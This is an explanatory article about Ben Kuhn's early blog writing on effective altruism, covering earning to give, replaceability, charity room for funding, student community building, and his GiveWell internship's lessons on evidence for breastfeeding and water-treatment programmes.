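# Ben Kuhn's early writing on giving, charity evaluation and the growth of effective altruism, 2013–2015

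## Ben Kuhn and effective altruism in the early 2010s

Ben Kuhn is a software engineer who began blogging about charity as a Harvard undergraduate and continued while working as a data scientist in San Francisco. He wrote about effective altruism (EA), the project of using evidence and reason to find the best ways to improve the world, and about the movement that formed around it. His list of posts includes 44 from 2013 to 2015 tagged "altruism". Many discuss decisions facing people who plan to give away a substantial share of their income, including whether to earn money to donate or do charitable work themselves.

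Kuhn first heard the case for giving at 15 and rejected it. He told Pablo Stafforini in a 2014 interview that the philosopher Peter Singer had come to his high school to present the argument that had made Singer famous. Singer argued that anyone would rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it ruined their clothes, that a donation can save a child far away for a similar sacrifice, and that we therefore have a duty to give. He asked people to give only the share of their income that would end world poverty if everyone gave it. Kuhn and his friends saw no utilitarian reason (one based on the total good done) to stop short of giving away everything beyond what people need to survive. Since Singer clearly didn't live in a cardboard box, they called him a hypocrite and stopped listening. In the autumn of 2013, Kuhn published a post titled *It's not utilitarian to live in a cardboard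 box*.

Some time in the next two years he came across an essay that changed his mind, "Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others" by the blogger Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain. It led him to GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities. By his last year of school he professed some version of effective altruism, though he hadn't heard the name. In the spring of his first year at Harvard he started going to local meetups of Less Wrong, an online forum about rationality, and people there introduced him to the students behind Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy, later Harvard Effective Altruism. Almost all of them left after that spring, and Kuhn became president more or less by default. He served as co-president for two years and credited another student, John Sturm, with getting the group to do things. He left Harvard early to work at Theorem, a small financial technology firm, and moved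 in 2015 to Wave, whose app sent money cheaply to East Africa.

So he wrote as an insider, though a very young one, and the movement he was inside was tiny.

### The organisations

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, created GiveWell to find the few charities that do the most good per dollar. Older evaluators such as Charity Navigator mostly looked for fraud and bloated administration and did not judge whether a ballet company or a malaria programme was the better cause. GiveWell did, and in mid-2013 its first choice was the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, and its second was GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor families in Kenya.

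In *Downgrading confidence in earning to give*, a short post from early 2013, Kuhn noted that GiveWell still had only six employees, though it had wanted eight by the end of 2012. The researcher Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2013), put its projected budget for 2014 at $1.2 million, up from $850,000. Donors who followed its advice gave much more. GiveWell tracked $17.36 million in donations to its top charities in 2013, more than half of it from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

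The rest came from many donors, a few of whom gave most of the money. Shulman reported in Reflective Disequilibrium's *Recent linear growth at Giving What We Can* (2014) that, excluding Good Ventures, 3,899 donors gave $5.8 million in 2012. Of these, 3,223 gave less than $1,000 each and supplied about 9% of the total. The 95 donors who gave $10,000 or more supplied about two thirds. A student with a good salary ahead of him could reasonably expect his donations to matter in a group of that size, which helps explain why Kuhn and his readers argued so closely over individual donations.

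Giving What We Can asked for a promise. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill launched it in November 2009, and its members pledged at least 10% of their income to charities that fight poverty. According to Giving What We Can, 64 people had joined within a year, and volunteers ran everything until the summer of 2012. By the end of 2013 it had 407 members. Shulman pointed out that it had added 107 people in 2011, 107 in 2012 and 120 in 2013, which looks like a straight line, and that hiring paid staff had made no visible difference, though the staff might have been holding off a slowdown. A commenter objected that exponential growth with one unusually good middle year can also look straight. Shulman agreed that he would not bet much on any model with so few points. (The organisation counted 9,602 members by 2024.)

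MacAskill and his former student Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, to give career advice to people who wanted to do good. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A New Donor Movement Seeks to Put Data Ahead of Passion* (2013) reported that the group had more than 1,000 members that November, and that MacAskill estimated their average age to be in the late twenties to early thirties.

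In 2013, Singer gave a TED talk on effective altruism, which had almost 700,000 views by the following January. GiveWell had 2,460 more small donors in the first three quarters of 2013 than in the same months of 2012; the increase a year earlier was 813. Shulman credited the talk for the faster growth, and the timing fits, since growth was close to its old pace in the first quarter and jumped in the second. But a widely read newspaper article also came out in the second quarter, and the donor counts don't show how much of the jump was due to each.

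### Earning to give, and three other terms

That article was about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. MacAskill had argued in *Wall St, Charity, and Saving the World* (Practical Ethics, 2013) that a person can often do more good by funding charities than by working for them.

On 31 May 2013 The Washington Post ran Dylan Matthews's profile of Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old MIT graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm, lived with three roommates and gave his money away. An analyst at such a firm could earn well over $100,000. Donating $50,000 a year would save 20 lives annually at the $2,500 per life that Matthews quoted for the Against Malaria Foundation. Matthews also compared Ord, who had promised to give £1 million over his lifetime, with the hedge fund manager John Paulson, who made $5 billion in 2010. He calculated that if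 Paulson lived on $30,000 and donated the rest, he would save 3,000 times as many lives in one year as Ord could in eighty.

Earning to give probably became the movement's best-known idea mainly because anyone can follow that arithmetic. MacAskill was not entirely happy about this. In a comment under Kuhn's early 2013 post, he said that 80,000 Hours had been trying to broaden its message since November 2011, but that the idea was so "salient and sexy" that it spread on its own, and that journalists would never give "Work for a Charity Evaluator!" the same attention. He wanted people to use earning to give as a baseline for comparing careers, because its effect is easier to measure than that of many alternatives.

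The coverage obscured that distinction. 80,000 Hours had over 10,000 visitors in the two weeks around the article, and David Brooks replied in *The New York Times* that taking a job just for the money would probably corrode the person who took it. 80,000 Hours complained that its view was widely misunderstood, as it thought earning to give was the best path for only a fraction of people. GiveWell stayed out of career advice for a related reason, which it explained in *Our take on “earning to give”*: "Everyone's dollars are the same, but everyone's talents are different."

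Some of the misunderstanding came from within the movement. A former believer wrote in *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited* that the idea of earning to give as the optimal choice had "caught on" among effective altruists, despite what MacAskill said. The *Chronicle* article described Kuhn as a Harvard junior who was considering a career in computing in order to earn to give. He told the reporter that starting young was an advantage because "you never have to adjust your standard of living downward." By then he had published two posts doubting that donations were the best thing effective altruists had to offer.

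His doubts rested largely on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the job or made the gift if you had not. Kuhn used the idea in *Common objections to earning to give* in June 2013 to answer readers of the *Post* who thought Trigg was supporting a bad industry. He argued that if Trigg turned the job down, another programmer would take it, so his refusal would change little. Likewise, a gift to a well-run charity with good evidence achieves less than it appears to if the charity would have found the money anyway.

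A charity's room for more funding is how much more money it can use before extra money does noticeably less good. GiveWell judged that GAVI, a large funder of vaccines, appeared to have run out of room, and called this good news because it meant that other donors had met the need. There was a similar concern about GiveWell's first choice, the Against Malaria Foundation, which ended 2012 with substantial cash in reserve because it had tried and failed to spend the money at once. Even a charity with room for more funding may face diminishing returns, doing less good per dollar as it receives more.

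A meta-charity helps by directing other people's money or careers. Giving What We Can is the simplest case. Its 407 members had pledged more than $160 million, nearly all from future income, so if its tiny staff caused even a small part of that giving, a dollar spent on the staff could do more good than a dollar spent on bed nets. It is very hard to know how much of the giving they caused. Kuhn argued in *Replaceability in altruism* that such groups needed effective altruists' money more than bed-net charities did, because almost nobody outside the movement would fund them.

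### The posts, 2013–2015

Kuhn set himself a weekly target soon after he started blogging, and much of his early writing reads as if it was written to meet that target. The table lists his main posts on giving and effective altruism, with reading times from Replay, a site that carries his archive. Seasons are approximate.

| When | Post | Minutes | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 | *Downgrading confidence in earning to give* | 2 | Quick note |
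| June 2013 | *Common objections to earning to give* | 6 | Sorted newspaper comments, with replies |
| August 2013 | *Replaceability in altruism* | 3 | Quick note |
| September 2013 | *A conversation with Satvik Beri* | 7 | Notes of a talk about maximising earnings |
| December 2013 | *A critique of effective altruism* | 14 | Long essay |
| Winter 2013–14 | *Replaceability arguments are overblown* | 2 | Quick note |
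| Early 2014 | *What I learned from working at GiveWell* | 8 | First-hand report on a four-week internship |
| Summer 2014 | *Giving away money: a guide* | 10 | Practical guide |
| Summer 2014 | *Donation bunching for tax savings* | 3 | Short practical note |
| Summer 2014 | *How many causes should you give to?* | 6 | Argument |
| Second half of 2014 | Advice and notes on running a student group | 1–17 | Series from experience |
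| Autumn 2014 | *Spitballing EA career ideas* | 8 | Brainstorm |
| Winter 2014–15 | *Does donation matching work?* | 21 | Literature review |
| Early 2015 | *Donation matching survey results* | 11 | His own survey |
| Spring 2015 | *On being welcoming* | 4 | Short essay |
| Mid-2015 | *Effective altruism and growth* | 2 | Quick note |

Of the posts in the table, only the two on donation matching are built on systematic research. The GiveWell report and the student-group series get their authority from Kuhn's first-hand experience. The critique is long but consists almost wholly of argument, and Kuhn ended the August 2013 post by saying that he had listed the ideas he could think of off the top of his head.

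He was also quick to correct himself. In *Common objections* he had written that whoever took Trigg's place would probably be less ethical. A commenter, Adam Shriver, asked for evidence, and Kuhn struck out the remark and added a note explaining why. He later added a warning at the top of his 2013 post *My current plans* that many of his opinions had changed. By 2015 he felt that perfectionism was slowing him down and started a second blog, "scraps", for rougher work. He gave it up when readers kept submitting the rough posts, too, to Hacker News, a forum for programmers.

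### "Pretending to actually try"

Kuhn's best-known piece on the movement began as a "hypothetical apostasy", an exercise proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which you attack one of your strongest beliefs as hard as you can. Kuhn then softened the draft because he thought moderate, plausible criticisms would be more useful. Readers on Less Wrong noticed the restraint, and one of them, Vaniver, remarked that a call for more introspection looked self-serving from someone who was presumably good at it.

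Kuhn's central charge in *A critique of effective altruism* was that much of the movement was "pretending to actually try". Someone who pretends to try feels social pressure to improve the world and takes the first idea that comes to mind. Kuhn had once planned to improve it with software for checking mathematical proofs, which happened to combine his two best subjects, programming and mathematics. Someone who actually tries compares the options and takes the best one, even if it is unpleasant. Effective altruists knew this difference, he argued, but many stopped at any choice that looked acceptable by the movement's standards and then went by taste. They gave to global health because GiveWell had enough data there, which did not prove it was the best cause. They demanded great rigour about charities but chose careers by gut feeling. They could not explain why the Gates Foundation, which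 had billions and was interested in malaria, had left the Against Malaria Foundation for them to fund. He also complained that the membership was narrow, mostly white and upper-middle-class, and that newcomers were overwhelming the Facebook group, though in August he had called its discussion "still lively and interesting". His remedy was to add self-awareness to the movement's principles. Most of this rested on his impressions of people he knew, and he soon held it less firmly. In the interview with Stafforini, he explained the charge by saying that effective altruists had moved from trying to look good to outsiders to trying to look good to each other. He considered that an improvement, because the new audience was much harder to fool, and he doubted that it would ever have endorsed PlayPumps, the merry-go-round water pumps that won celebrity backing and then kept breaking down. He thought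 pretending to actually try was still a problem, but "probably not huge in the scheme of things", and admitted that he was not quite sure why.

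## Choosing between earning money, working directly and building the movement

Earning to give only works if there are good places to send the money, and this was the first thing Kuhn came to doubt. He became less confident in it early in 2013, after Holden Karnofsky described GiveWell's trouble finding more programmes for small donors to fund. Kuhn was probably reacting to GiveWell's *Trying (and failing) to find more funding gaps*, published that March.

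GiveWell spent much of 2012 looking for ways to fund more of the best-proven health programmes, mainly vaccines, iodised salt and vitamin A, even through a giant like UNICEF, but found none. Other funders filled some of the gaps while GiveWell was still investigating, and in other cases money turned out not to be the main obstacle. GAVI had passed its 2011–2015 fundraising target by mid-2011, and the Canadian government had recently granted about $150 million for vitamin A. Bed nets were the clearest exception. Karnofsky guessed that funders tend to fully fund programmes that are cheap per person. Vitamin A costs well under a dollar per child and only small children need it, while nets cost well over a dollar per person per year and everybody needs one.

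Nick Beckstead, a commenter, pointed out that the pattern depended on how you counted. Of the five broad kinds of programme he thought GiveWell knew best, three (nets, deworming and cash transfers) still needed more money. He drew a narrower lesson, that you can't pick a proven programme and assume you will find a way to fund more of it. The evidence supports this narrower claim, which was still a problem for a student planning to donate for several decades.

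### Answering the newspaper readers

Kuhn still defended earning to give. After the *Post* profiled Jason Trigg, Kuhn read the comments posted by noon the next day and sorted the attacks into five kinds.

Some readers said that Trigg was propping up a bad system. Kuhn answered with replaceability, which he thought effective altruists needed to discuss much more because it sounded obvious only after you had heard it. Others wanted clever people to reform finance instead. Kuhn replied that the industry made about $120 billion a year, so it should be willing to spend up to $60 billion a year to stop a reform that would halve its profits, and reformers would have to match that. By his figures, $60 billion was roughly the whole cost of curing malaria by 2020. Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments, writing that political outcomes are not proportional to spending in this way and that no industry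 has ever spent so large a share of its profits on lobbying. Kuhn had treated the most the industry could rationally spend as the amount reform would cost.

Some readers said that disease is only a symptom of poverty. He replied that the two form a loop, in which sick countries stay too poor to build the clinics that would make them healthier. Breaking the loop anywhere helps, and he thought disease was the easiest place for outsiders to do it, though he admitted that he knew little development economics. A fourth group said that nobody can know how much good a donation does. He answered that a careful estimate still beats intuition, but he did not know how to make that argument short enough to work in a comment thread.

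The last group said that the ends don't justify the means. Kuhn thought this might be the most important objection, because it showed that most people don't judge actions purely by their results, and he wanted to make judging them that way more appealing. Will MacAskill told him he didn't need to, writing that earning to give seemed to clash with an ethics of duty or virtue only because people forgot about replaceability.

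So the replies to two of the five objections depended on replaceability, and Kuhn already had doubts about it. He told one commenter that he didn't think anyone had tried to measure how finance firms' hiring responds to the supply of workers, and that at some firms a new recruit might not be replacing anybody.

### What outsiders will not fund

In August he applied the idea to donations in *Replaceability in altruism*. Starting from GiveWell's experience, he argued that an open charity with impressive staff and good evidence will probably find funding without committed altruists, because its merits are plain to donors who have never heard of effective altruism. Other useful work attracts hardly anyone from outside the movement, so committed altruists should concentrate on that.

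Kuhn had five candidates:

- **Starting things.** This takes more initiative than writing a cheque. He and some friends were considering building web apps for the movement, which he thought volunteers who cared about it would do better than hired programmers.
- **Working for effective altruist organisations.** Every one he had talked to had trouble finding people, though he knew plenty who seemed suitable. He wondered if earning to give had caught on so well that they never applied.
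- **Building the community.** The Facebook group had grown about sixfold since he joined, and he thought that keeping up the quality of discussion through much more growth would take work that members couldn't hand to outsiders.
- **Making risky donations.** Most donors are unhappy when a charity gets no results. Someone who cares only about the expected good can back long shots, much as a venture capitalist does, and may find better bargains there because others stay away.
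- **Funding meta-charities** such as 80,000 Hours.

Only the last two are ways of giving money. The post is mostly a case for spending your time differently, and Satvik Beri said it had nudged him away from earning to give and towards research. A month later, he talked Kuhn through ways to maximise his earnings. John Maxwell preferred that the movement err towards earning, since it is easier to leave a well-paid career for a charity than the reverse. Gregory Lewis worried that meta-charities would look bad to a cynic, who would see effective altruists giving money to an organisation that pays effective altruists.

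Kuhn did not say what happens to the money that a replaceable gift displaces, and his conclusion depends on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give $1,000 to a bed-net charity and there is an 80% chance that another donor would otherwise have filled the same gap. On average, your gift adds $200 to the charity and frees $800 for the other donor. If that donor gives the $800 to something just as good, your gift has done $1,000 worth of good. If the money goes to something half as good, the total is $600, and if the donor spends it on themselves, the total is $200. If *p* is the chance of displacement and *r* is how good the other donor's next choice is compared with the nets, each dollar you give is worth (1 − *p*) + *pr*. In the middle case, a meta-charity that nobody else would fund is the better choice if a dollar there does more good than 60 cents spent on bed nets.

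For a charity on GiveWell's list, *r* may well be high, since many of the displaced donors were GiveWell readers who would move on to its next recommendation. That makes Kuhn's argument much weaker for those charities than it looks. The argument is stronger where the displaced money would have gone to something much worse or not been donated at all.

### Would the malaria charity run out?

Lucas Zamprogno objected that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), though decently funded, still put each extra dollar to good use. He thought AMF had failed to spend some of its money in 2012 because of an unusual surge in donations, and that it could now use many millions of dollars more.

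Kuhn replied that he was worried AMF could run out of room for more funding within a couple of years. GiveWell had already met the funding needs of VillageReach, an earlier favourite. If the money GiveWell moved kept doubling, it would send AMF $10 million in 2013 and $20 million in 2014. GiveWell's analysis estimated that AMF could use at most $35 million to $67 million, so two years of growth would bring donations close to the lower figure. Greg Colbourn objected to calling this a worry, because he thought running out of cheap ways to save lives would be a triumph.

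The trouble came sooner than Kuhn expected. GiveWell took AMF off its list of top charities before the end of 2013 because it doubted that AMF had room for more funding, though donors who followed GiveWell still gave it millions. AMF had been slow to commit the money it held, even though there were still people who needed nets. This was closer to Zamprogno's account. GiveWell put AMF back on the list in 2014.

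The forecast looks worse over a longer period. GiveWell (2022) described supporting AMF's expansion into Nigeria, which had more than a quarter of the world's malaria cases and deaths in 2020. By 2022 GiveWell expected to run short of money before it ran short of good programmes. Robert Daoust had suggested in a comment on the March 2013 post that demand for bed nets might never be saturated, because people's nets soon need replacing.

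Kuhn's premise that outsiders will pay for proven work has also turned out to depend on who the outsiders are. When the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell directed about $15 million to urgent needs that the cuts had created, and was looking into more than $100 million of further grants. About $3 million of the initial funding went on preparing campaigns in five countries that give children malaria-preventing drugs in the rainy season. Governments had seemed to have such well-evidenced programmes covered in 2013, but by 2025 donors could no longer assume that someone else would fund them.

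### Harmful jobs

The following winter, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn reconsidered the claim that you may take a job in a harmful industry because somebody else would otherwise do it. He had wanted to publicise this claim in June, but now thought it was false or impossible to check in most practical cases.

His first reason was that many firms have no fixed number of places. Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people earning to give, hired everyone who met its standard, so a recruit there took nobody's job and added one person to the firm. (He added that he strongly believed Jane Street did nothing unethical.) His second reason came from textbook economics. Let *S* measure how strongly the number of willing workers responds to pay, and *D* how strongly firms' hiring does. When one more person enters the market, pay falls slightly, some other workers drop out and firms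 hire a little more. Kuhn used *D*/(*S* + *D*) for the applicants' share of the resulting gains, and in the same model it is also the number of jobs the newcomer adds. If *S* and *D* are equal, the newcomer adds half a job. You are fully replaceable only if *D* is zero, meaning that firms hire the same number of people regardless of pay. Lastly, he argued that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out cleanly what would have happened without you.

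Paul Christiano, who had tried to model the problem on his own blog, agreed that many, and perhaps most, uses of replaceability by effective altruists made their analysis worse. But he thought Kuhn had overcorrected. He argued that a firm's hiring standard depends on how crowded its whole industry is, so it rises gradually as people enter, and your joining Jane Street may leave somebody without a job elsewhere a year later. He also saw no reason to assume, when the effect is unknown, that you add a whole extra worker. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that taking a job usually adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. That range excludes adding a whole job or none, and it leaves someone in a harmful industry responsible for a real part of the harm.

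This is mostly consistent with the August post, because one donor's $1,000 will buy the same nets as another's, whereas a charity that can't find a good researcher may go without one. Kuhn had made that contrast himself while arguing with Zamprogno. His August claim that effective altruist organisations struggled to hire also fits his winter claim that trading firms did too. Aaron Tucker argued in the comments that if firms with that much money couldn't find enough people, top charities probably couldn't either.

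Kuhn's use of replaceability is harder to reconcile. In August he had said that it applied to giving "just as much as to career choice", but by winter he thought it applied rather badly to career choice. Donors' plans are at least as opaque as firms' hiring, so if it is hard to tell who would have taken your job, it is at least as hard to tell who would have made your donation. The August list is still useful for deciding where to look for neglected work, but not for ranking the options.

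Todd also told Kuhn that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that a replaceable worker does no harm, only that people's impact is typically smaller than it appears. The organisation soon gave even that claim less emphasis. In *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, Todd (2015) recalled that replaceability had been one of its key early ideas, illustrated by a surgeon whose 100 life-saving operations do not save 100 extra lives. He now held that when someone turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty because nobody else suitable is available. This is close to Kuhn's first point, and it makes direct work look better in a beneficial job and worse in a harmful one.

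### Bringing in more people

Kuhn knew community building better than anything else on the August list. He and his co-president took Harvard Effective Altruism from a single member to a board of ten, with scores of regulars at its talks. In *Thoughts on outreach*, written in the summer of 2014, he reviewed what had worked and found that much of what he had expected to work hadn't.

Kuhn had hoped to win over a few friends who would recruit their own friends, but each new person tended to be less keen than the one before. Pressing his friends put them off, and many became interested only once he stopped. Peter Singer drew more people than a 350-seat room could hold, but Kuhn thought most of them had little interest in the group's other activities. The group met two of its most dedicated members, who both later joined the board, at its booth at the start-of-year activities fair. Members also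 approached passers-by with a dollar bill and asked which of three charities should get it. This added many people to the mailing list with very little effort, though few of them came back. A series of dinners with speakers produced good discussions, but attendance fell during both terms, and the group lost touch with many of the autumn guests because it had nothing else for them to do.

Kuhn concluded that the best methods picked out people with a latent interest, and he was not sure it was useful to try to create interest where there was none. His evidence came from one group at one unusual university, as he warned, and the booth's success depended on two people. The next spring he discussed a drawback of recruiting people who already find the idea appealing, which is that it mostly brings in people similar to the existing members.

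In *On being welcoming*, Kuhn counted the active effective altruists he knew. Only one, Singer, was over 50. He knew perhaps two political conservatives, one artist, one lawyer and one teacher. He wrote that nobody meant to keep others out, but members talked in jargon, steered conversations to their favourite subjects and let newcomers sit quietly in a corner. One conference's application form asked people to describe a non-technical system they had hacked. He thought members lost out too, since he could already predict what another utilitarian programmer would say. His best suggestion, according to Patheos' *Desiring Abundance of Life, Not Just Absence of Sin*, was to stop trying to convert newcomers and "try to get them to convince you of something."

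Some of the most useful replies were about earning to give. The blogger Aceso Under Glass reported that every non-programmer who had attended the Seattle meetings and talked to her about it had felt alienated by the talk of earning and choosing charities, because they could afford to give so little. Another commenter feared that earning to give would draw exceptional people away from riskier and more valuable careers. Kuhn doubted that it made anyone more cautious. He thought it gave people who were already cautious an acceptable option, because the movement gave more status to a moderately successful donor than to someone who tried several ambitious things and failed. This is in tension with the hope he expressed in August that effective altruists would be unusually willing to take risks.

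The thread then turned into an argument over whether Scott Alexander's angrier posts about feminism were driving women away, and whether complaining about those posts would drive conservatives away. Kuhn said the discussion was no longer useful and that he would delete any further comments. Evan Gaensbauer thought Kuhn had become too gloomy and wrote him an open letter asking him not to give up on building the community.

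Other readers had worried that making the movement more welcoming would dilute it. Kuhn replied in *Effective altruism and growth*, in mid-2015, that he didn't want to put much effort into explicit growth anyway, especially at the expense of evaluation. The movement was young, and he expected it to find much better ideas if it kept looking. He also thought careful self-criticism was what attracted people, and cited GiveWell, which had spent hardly any time on promotion but had still nearly doubled the money it moved every year. That example is weaker than he made it sound, because a good deal of the money came through Good Ventures and a burst of publicity. Oliver Habryka agreed with him about growth but saw a separate job for people who run meetups, mentoring and workshops for existing members, which would also bring in some new ones.

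### Wave, grift and Anthropic

When Kuhn joined Wave that year, he chose direct work, though at a venture-backed company rather than a charity. Four years later, Kuhn (2019) wrote in *Why and how to start a for-profit company serving emerging markets* that Wave had become by far the biggest sender of remittances to Kenya and Ghana and had saved its users and their families more than $100 million. He expected its newer business, mobile money systems within Africa, to do far more good if it succeeded. The $100 million is the figure for the whole company. By the reasoning of his 2013 posts, his own contribution would be the part Wave could not have achieved without him. He also kept donating, so he never had to choose a single path.

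By 2022 effective altruism no longer had the shortage of money on which Kuhn had based his case for meta-charities. Donors had committed about $50 billion to the movement, and in May Kuhn warned on its forum that the biggest risk of spending so freely was grift, meaning people who turn up for the money. He ranked it above the two dangers that others were discussing, that lavish spending looked bad and that it biased people's judgement. The worst damage, however, came from a donor. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had gone into finance to earn to give and was one of the movement's largest donors. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

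That same month he offered management advice to anyone building an organisation in the movement, and in December he published notes on the problems such organisations commonly have. In 2023, after about eight years at Wave, Kuhn stepped down as its chief technology officer and joined the AI company Anthropic, where he has written mostly about managing teams and running large projects.

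## Judging the evidence for charities and for donation matching

Most of Kuhn's posts about donations accepted GiveWell's research without examining it. He interned there for about four weeks over the winter break of 2013–14 and did some of the research himself. In *What I learned from working at GiveWell*, Kuhn (2014) admitted that he hadn't grasped how hard it is to know anything about public health. His two main examples were programmes that sound almost certain to work.

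### Clean water and breast milk

Dirty water carries bacteria that cause diarrhoea, a major killer, so giving villages chlorine or filters ought to save lives. To test this, researchers supplied some villages and not others, then asked families how often they had diarrhoea. Families with cleaner water reported less, but they knew their water was cleaner, which may have influenced their answers. In blinded trials, where families could not tell whether their water was treated, the effect disappeared.

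Both the blinded and the unblinded trials had methodological problems, so Kuhn couldn't tell which way the evidence pointed. GiveWell described itself as "ambivalent". Kuhn guessed that if clean water really did nothing, it was because people who caught diarrhoea from their wells were also catching it elsewhere. GiveWell's founders read the post before he published it and asked for only one change. They advised him, rightly as it turned out, to soften his summary of the water evidence because it was too negative.

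Kuhn's own assignment was breastfeeding, which another temporary researcher had reviewed for GiveWell in 2012, according to 80,000 Hours' *Thoughts on my experience working at GiveWell* (2013). The Global Burden of Disease study, a large international effort to estimate what people die of, had concluded that better breastfeeding could prevent up to 800,000 deaths a year. It relied on *Breastfeeding and the risk for diarrhea morbidity and mortality* (Lamberti, Fischer Walker and colleagues, 2011). That paper pooled observational studies, in which researchers record what mothers do without trying to change it. Kuhn reported that in the first six months, partly breastfed babies were over four times as likely to die as exclusively breastfed ones, and babies who got no breast milk were fourteen times as likely.

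He seems to have misread the first figure. Lamberti and colleagues put the risk of death from any cause at 2.84 times for partly breastfed babies, and their figure of 4.62 times is for deaths from diarrhoea. The figure of fourteen is right, but it came from two studies and had a confidence interval of about 6 to 34.

Researchers can't ethically tell a random group of mothers not to breastfeed, but they can offer counselling to a random group, which often nearly doubles breastfeeding rates. Most such trials were too small to study deaths but recorded them anyway, because a baby who dies drops out of the trial. When Kuhn pooled these deaths, he found slightly more in the groups that got counselling, a difference that was almost statistically significant. He called this "totally inconsistent" with the observational results.

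Kuhn called his analysis "somewhat irresponsible" in a footnote. Many of the trials were cluster-randomised, meaning researchers assigned whole villages or clinics to a group. Babies in one village share its water, clinic and epidemics, so a second baby from the same village adds less information than a baby from somewhere new. If each village has *m* babies and ρ measures how alike they are, the effective sample size is the number of babies divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. In an invented example with 50 babies per village and a ρ of only 0.02, 1,000 babies give about as much information as 500 independent ones. Kuhn didn't have the raw data to correct for this, so his result looked more certain than it was.

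He didn't mention another reason for caution. Counselling changes how only some mothers feed their babies, so even if the observational figures are right, a trial should find a much smaller effect. In the trials that GiveWell later pooled, counselling raised exclusive breastfeeding from 18% to 40%. If all the other babies were partly breastfed and 2.84 times as likely to die, deaths would fall by about 16%, which small trials can easily miss. *Cost-Effectiveness of Peer Counselling for the Promotion of Exclusive Breastfeeding in Uganda* cites a Ugandan trial in which 3 babies per 1,000 died in the control group and 8 per 1,000 in the counselled group. With 400 babies in each group, that would mean about one death against three, too few to show that counselling did harm.

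So Kuhn's pooled trials are weak evidence against the observational studies, but the observational studies also have a serious weakness. Illness may cause a baby to stop breastfeeding, rather than the reverse. Lamberti and colleagues thought this kind of bias likely or highly likely in most of their studies. Kuhn suspected differences between countries instead. In some places mothers wean too early, in others they start contaminated solid food too early, and in others they start solids so late that the baby stops growing properly. None of the figures for deaths from all causes at that age drew on more than three studies, which could hardly cover all these differences.

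Of more than 50 decent trials, only 11 had measured any effect on health, and they had no common set of measures. Kuhn made a table of all the effects and stared at it until he had some intuition about what was going on. One team had assigned mothers to groups by alternating the week of birth, which he called "um, not very random".

### What GiveWell was like from the inside

Kuhn had thought of research as reading the papers and working out the answer, but he found it draining. He had to keep dozens of studies in his head while deciding which unresolved question to pursue, and a wrong choice could waste hours. He could imagine people differing by orders of magnitude in how well they did this, which helped him understand why GiveWell said it was short of people.

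He also came to understand its thoroughness, which had struck him as excessive. A colleague described checking how GiveDirectly, the cash-transfer charity, had audited its field workers' records of which houses had thatched roofs. She compared GiveDirectly's spreadsheets with each other to make sure that it had marked any house with a discrepancy for another check. Kuhn first wrote that she had compared an aerial photograph of every village with a spreadsheet, but he later corrected this, explaining that he had come into the meeting late and misunderstood. In one village every house was marked, which turned out to be only a copying error. Earlier mistakes had been far more serious. Errors in a standard reference work had radically changed the estimated value of deworming, and a chart that was important to the case for VillageReach had not shown that data were missing.

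Critics often accused GiveWell of being afraid of risk and of funding only what was easy to measure. Kuhn thought they had misread it. In his account, GiveWell discounted surprising estimates heavily because most of them shrink when someone looks harder, and this pushed it towards simple, well-tested programmes. A risk-averse donor would accept a lower average result in exchange for more certainty, and Kuhn saw no sign of GiveWell doing that. He pointed out that about half its resources now went to GiveWell Labs, which was looking into subjects such as open borders and threats to human survival. (Labs later became Open Philanthropy, a separate grantmaker.)

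Kuhn let Aaron Gertler repost the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2021, adding that he was not sure how far he still endorsed its takeaways, though the stories still seemed interesting. He didn't say which ones he doubted. GiveWell was already reconsidering water programs by then.

### GiveWell changes its mind about water

GiveWell had been estimating chlorination's effect on deaths indirectly. According to its footnotes to *A major update in our assessment of water quality interventions*, chlorination cut diarrhoea by 23% in poor countries, and gut infections caused 14.5% of deaths among children under five. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 3% in deaths among young children, which made chlorine dispensers roughly as cost-effective as handing out cash.

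In mid-2020 the economist Michael Kremer, who had helped run the first trial of the dispensers, sent GiveWell some early results. His team had pooled data on deaths from 15 water trials, most of which were not designed to measure deaths. Kuhn had tried much the same thing with breastfeeding. Counting deaths also avoids much of the problem with the old water trials, because families are less likely to forget a child's death than a bout of diarrhoea. Kremer's team estimated that treating water cut deaths among young children by about a quarter.

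GiveWell pooled the chlorination trials itself and estimated that chlorination cut deaths by 14%, with a confidence interval from 32% fewer deaths to 10% more. After adjusting for local conditions, it expected the actual programmes to cut deaths by 6% to 11%. It now rated chlorine dispensers as four to eight times as cost-effective as giving cash. In January 2022 it recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million to Evidence Action, the charity that ran the dispensers in Kenya, Malawi and Uganda.

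Even the 14% is hard to explain, because gut infections cause about that share of deaths. Chlorine would have to prevent nearly all of those deaths or protect children in some other way. GiveWell wrote in *Water Quality Interventions* that "we do not view the evidence underlying it as strong". J-PAL, a research network specialising in randomised trials, offers some support, reporting that free community dispensers in Kenya reduced child deaths.

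But far fewer people were using the dispensers than expected. Researchers in Kenya noticed that households were chlorinating less water than Evidence Action's monitoring indicated. In its September 2025 *Lookback*, GiveWell lowered its estimate for the whole grant from seven times the value of cash to five. GiveWell also paid for independent surveys in Malawi and Uganda, where surveyors found fewer than 2 million users instead of the expected 5 million.

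Evidence Action's own employees had been testing the water for chlorine by adding a chemical that turns pink and matching the shade to a colour wheel. The light affected how the shade looked, and employees had some reason to want a positive result. When the charity began asking for photographs of each test, the measured rate of chlorination fell by 20 percentage points. Employees may also have visited too many of the keenest households.

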